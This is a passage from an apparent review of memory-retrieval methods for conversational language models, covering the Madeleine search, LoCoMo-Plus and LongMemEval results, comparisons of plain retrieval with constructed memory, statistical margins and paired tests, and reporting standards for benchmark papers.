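*s*(*q*, *m*) = cos(*E*(*q*), *E*(*m*)) + cos(*E*_θ(*q*), *E*(*m*))

*E* is the original embedding model, and *E*_θ is the trained copy. Only the new message passes through the trained copy, so a developer can keep all the stored embeddings. The search needs no language model, and encoding a message takes 70.5 milliseconds instead of 37.9. For the item about salsa lessons and the office party, the untrained search ranked the cue 39th, and Madeleine ranked it first.

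Training an embedding model for looser connections can weaken literal matching. Accuracy on ordinary LoCoMo questions hardly changed with a 4-billion-parameter model, but fell from 63.5% to 60.9% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Seven set-ups under one protocol

Shi ran most of these systems with the same answering model (gpt-4.1-mini), the same judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and the released LoCoMo-Plus prompts. The plain search and Madeleine each retrieved three turns, along with the turns on either side. Scores are percentages.

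| | Model calls to build the memory | Tokens per probe | Causal | State | Goal | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0 | 18,776 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| Plain search (Qwen3-Embedding-4B) | 0 | 378 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 38.0 | 39.7 |
| T-Mem, three scenes | 689 | 307 | 48.5 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 21.0 | 33.7 |
| HyperMem | 1,095 | 7,817 | 66.3 | 53.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 52.9 |
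| Madeleine | 0 | 375 | 59.7 | 57.3 | 45.7 | 46.7 | 52.4 |
| T-Mem with Madeleine | 689 | 305 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| HyperMem with Madeleine | 1,095 | 7,814 | 72.3 | 71.0 | 59.0 | 64.0 | 66.6 |

HyperMem with Madeleine's search scored 66.6%, the highest among the systems Shi ran, which did not include JustMem. On its own, Madeleine matched HyperMem with about a twentieth of the text and no model calls to build the memory.

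Only part of the improvement in the combined systems comes from learned associations. HyperMem's code leaves out an instruction that its embedding model expects with each query. Adding the instruction raised the score from 52.9% to 60.6%, and Madeleine added six more points. An outdated embedding model had made T-Mem's design look much worse than it is. Replacing that model with an untrained Qwen3-Embedding-4B raised the score from 33.7% to 53.9%, and Madeleine again added six points.

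Madeleine also helps less when the model reads ten retrieved turns instead of three. With ten, plain search scored 49.9% and Madeleine averaged 53.3%, a difference too small to rule out chance. Madeleine's main strength is ranking the cue near the top, which matters most when the developer wants short prompts.

Madeleine scored 20.3 points higher than plain search on states and 16.7 higher on goals, but only 8.7 higher on values and 5.2 higher on causal items. *PreCoMem* shows a similar pattern with a very different method. Its user profile added about five points each on goals and states, three on values and one on causal items. Causal cues leave the least room for improvement because plain search already finds most of them.

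### Plain retrieval and constructed memory

Two other studies from October 2026 examined whether elaborate memories are worth building. Neither used LoCoMo-Plus, so their results mainly concern direct questions.

Bao and colleagues compared RAW-RAG, their plain search over the original messages, with up to 12 memory systems on four benchmarks. RAW-RAG came first among the memory systems in six of seven combinations of benchmark and answering model, but some of its leads were small. It scored 87.53% to Memora's 87.40% on LongMemEval, and 93.70% to EverMemOS's 93.05% on LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini. The results are stronger evidence that a plain search can match complex systems than that it beats them.

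The experiments that changed one part at a time are more informative. On MemoryAgentBench, a collection of memory tasks from 14 sources, replacing the original text with extracted facts lowered RAW-RAG's score by 19.6 points. Adding summaries lowered it by nearly six points, as did adding a graph of related entities. Bao and colleagues also tested Mem0 without letting it update or delete records, and its LoCoMo score rose from 67.36% to 69.42%.

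They argue that earlier papers underestimated plain retrieval by testing weak versions of it. In 14 earlier papers, they found baselines that retrieved large blocks of text, returned too few results or did no reranking.

Zhou and colleagues show how much the choice of embedding model matters. With the small model MiniLM, a search over all the original turns scored 63.2% on LongMemEval-S, just behind the memory system LightMem at 64.0%. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the same search scored 78.0%. Testing the search only with MiniLM would have suggested that LightMem was slightly better.

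To make the comparison fairer, they kept each system's stored records fixed and tried eight search methods with eight limits on how much text was retrieved. Raw history still worked best overall. With the same search method and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the best raw-history set-up beat the best memory system by 73.2% to 69.0% on LongMemEval-S, and by 57.7% to 54.4% on BEAM's shortest conversations. Building the memories took from 6 minutes to more than three and a half hours per LongMemEval-S history, while plain retrieval only required indexing the text.

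Memory systems did better in some conditions. On questions that the history can't answer, they led by 6.7 points on LongMemEval-S and 15 on BEAM. They also led on LongMemEval-S when a very small model wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues built the memories with a mid-sized Qwen model, and systems designed around other models might have produced better records with those models.

*MemFit* (2026) is a counterexample, showing that extra structure can help when the baseline is fair. It compares its memory design, which adds summaries, neighbouring messages and a wider search, with plain retrieval over the same stored data, using the same embedding models, reranker and answering model. The design scored 4.6 to 7.9 points higher on LoCoMo with each of five answering models.

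The case for structure may be stronger for implicit constraints. In Shi's runs, HyperMem with the corrected instruction scored 60.6%, while plain search using the same embedding model and ten turns scored 49.9%. HyperMem gave the model much more text, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since giving the model the whole conversation scored only 44.9%. A fair test would give plain search the same number of tokens as HyperMem.

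### How far chance can move a score

LoCoMo-Plus has only 401 implicit items, and another 401 written in the same way would give a somewhat different score. If a system passes a share *p* of *n* independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For *p* = 0.45 and *n* = 401, the margin is 0.049, or about five points either way. Full-context gpt-4.1-mini's 44.9% is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 50%. For any single type of constraint, with about 100 items, the margin is about ten points, so many of the differences between types in Shi's table could be chance.

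The items are also not independent, because about 40 of them come from each of the ten conversations. If results within a conversation had a correlation of just 0.02, the variance would be 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78 times as large, and the margin of error would grow from 4.9 to 6.5 points.

When two systems reply to the same probes, a paired test is more precise than comparing their separate margins of error. It uses only the items on which the systems differ. Suppose system A passes 20 more items than system B, a lead of five points. If A alone passes 40 items and B alone passes 20, a lead this large would rarely arise by chance (*p* ≈ 0.01). If the numbers are 90 and 70, the lead is the same, but chance could easily explain it (*p* ≈ 0.13). A reader can't tell from the two total scores which case applies.

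The number after a "±" sign often covers only part of the uncertainty in a score. Chen and colleagues report 79.61 ± 0.12 for JustMem on LoCoMo and 79.08 ± 0.26 for LightMem. They repeated the answering and judging five times with the same stored memories, and the ± figures show only how much the scores varied across those repeats. Their paired test gives *p* = 0.53, so the two systems are effectively tied, even though the gap between their scores is larger than either ± figure.

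### What a report has to state

Readers can compare two scores only if they know what else differed between the runs. The table lists the details a report should include, with an example of how much each can matter.

| Detail to report | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| The exact answering model | Bao and colleagues list full context on LoCoMo at 72.3% with GPT-4o-mini and 80.6% with GPT-4.1-mini |
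| The full prompts, including any hint that memory is needed | T-Mem's LoCoMo score rose from 80.26% to 93.70% when Guo and colleagues used HyperMem's answering set-up, which asks for step-by-step reasoning |
| The retrieval budget, in records and in tokens | T-Mem with Madeleine scored 59.9% with three scenes and 49.9% with ten |
| The judge and its instructions | Shi's full-context runs of gpt-4.1-mini scored 44.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge and 37.7% with gpt-4.1-mini |
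| The number of runs, and what each run repeated | Three trainings of Madeleine scored 63.3%, 66.6% and 68.6% inside HyperMem |
| Error bars, and a paired test for each claimed lead | JustMem's half-point lead over LightMem disappears in a paired test |

A report should also list the embedding model, the excluded questions, and the code version. Anyone who publishes prompts should first search them for text from the test items.

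*D²ACCI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows much of this advice. The researchers' system scored 0.34 points higher on LoCoMo than their main reference system, and they describe the lead as within noise. They treat other teams' published scores as context because the models, judge prompts and retrieval budgets differ. For their own claims, they switch off one component at a time and run paired tests on the same questions. They also choose in advance which question types to watch, so that they can detect lower scores on temporal questions, for example, even if the average improves.

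They also record each step: the memories the system stored, the search results and their scores, what the system filtered out, and the final text the model read. Publishing these records with every reply and grade would let other researchers run their own paired tests, apply a different judge, or check whether the cue reached the model. Scores copied from another paper need a clear label, and a team that claims to beat full context should run that baseline itself, with the same prompts and judge it used for its own system.
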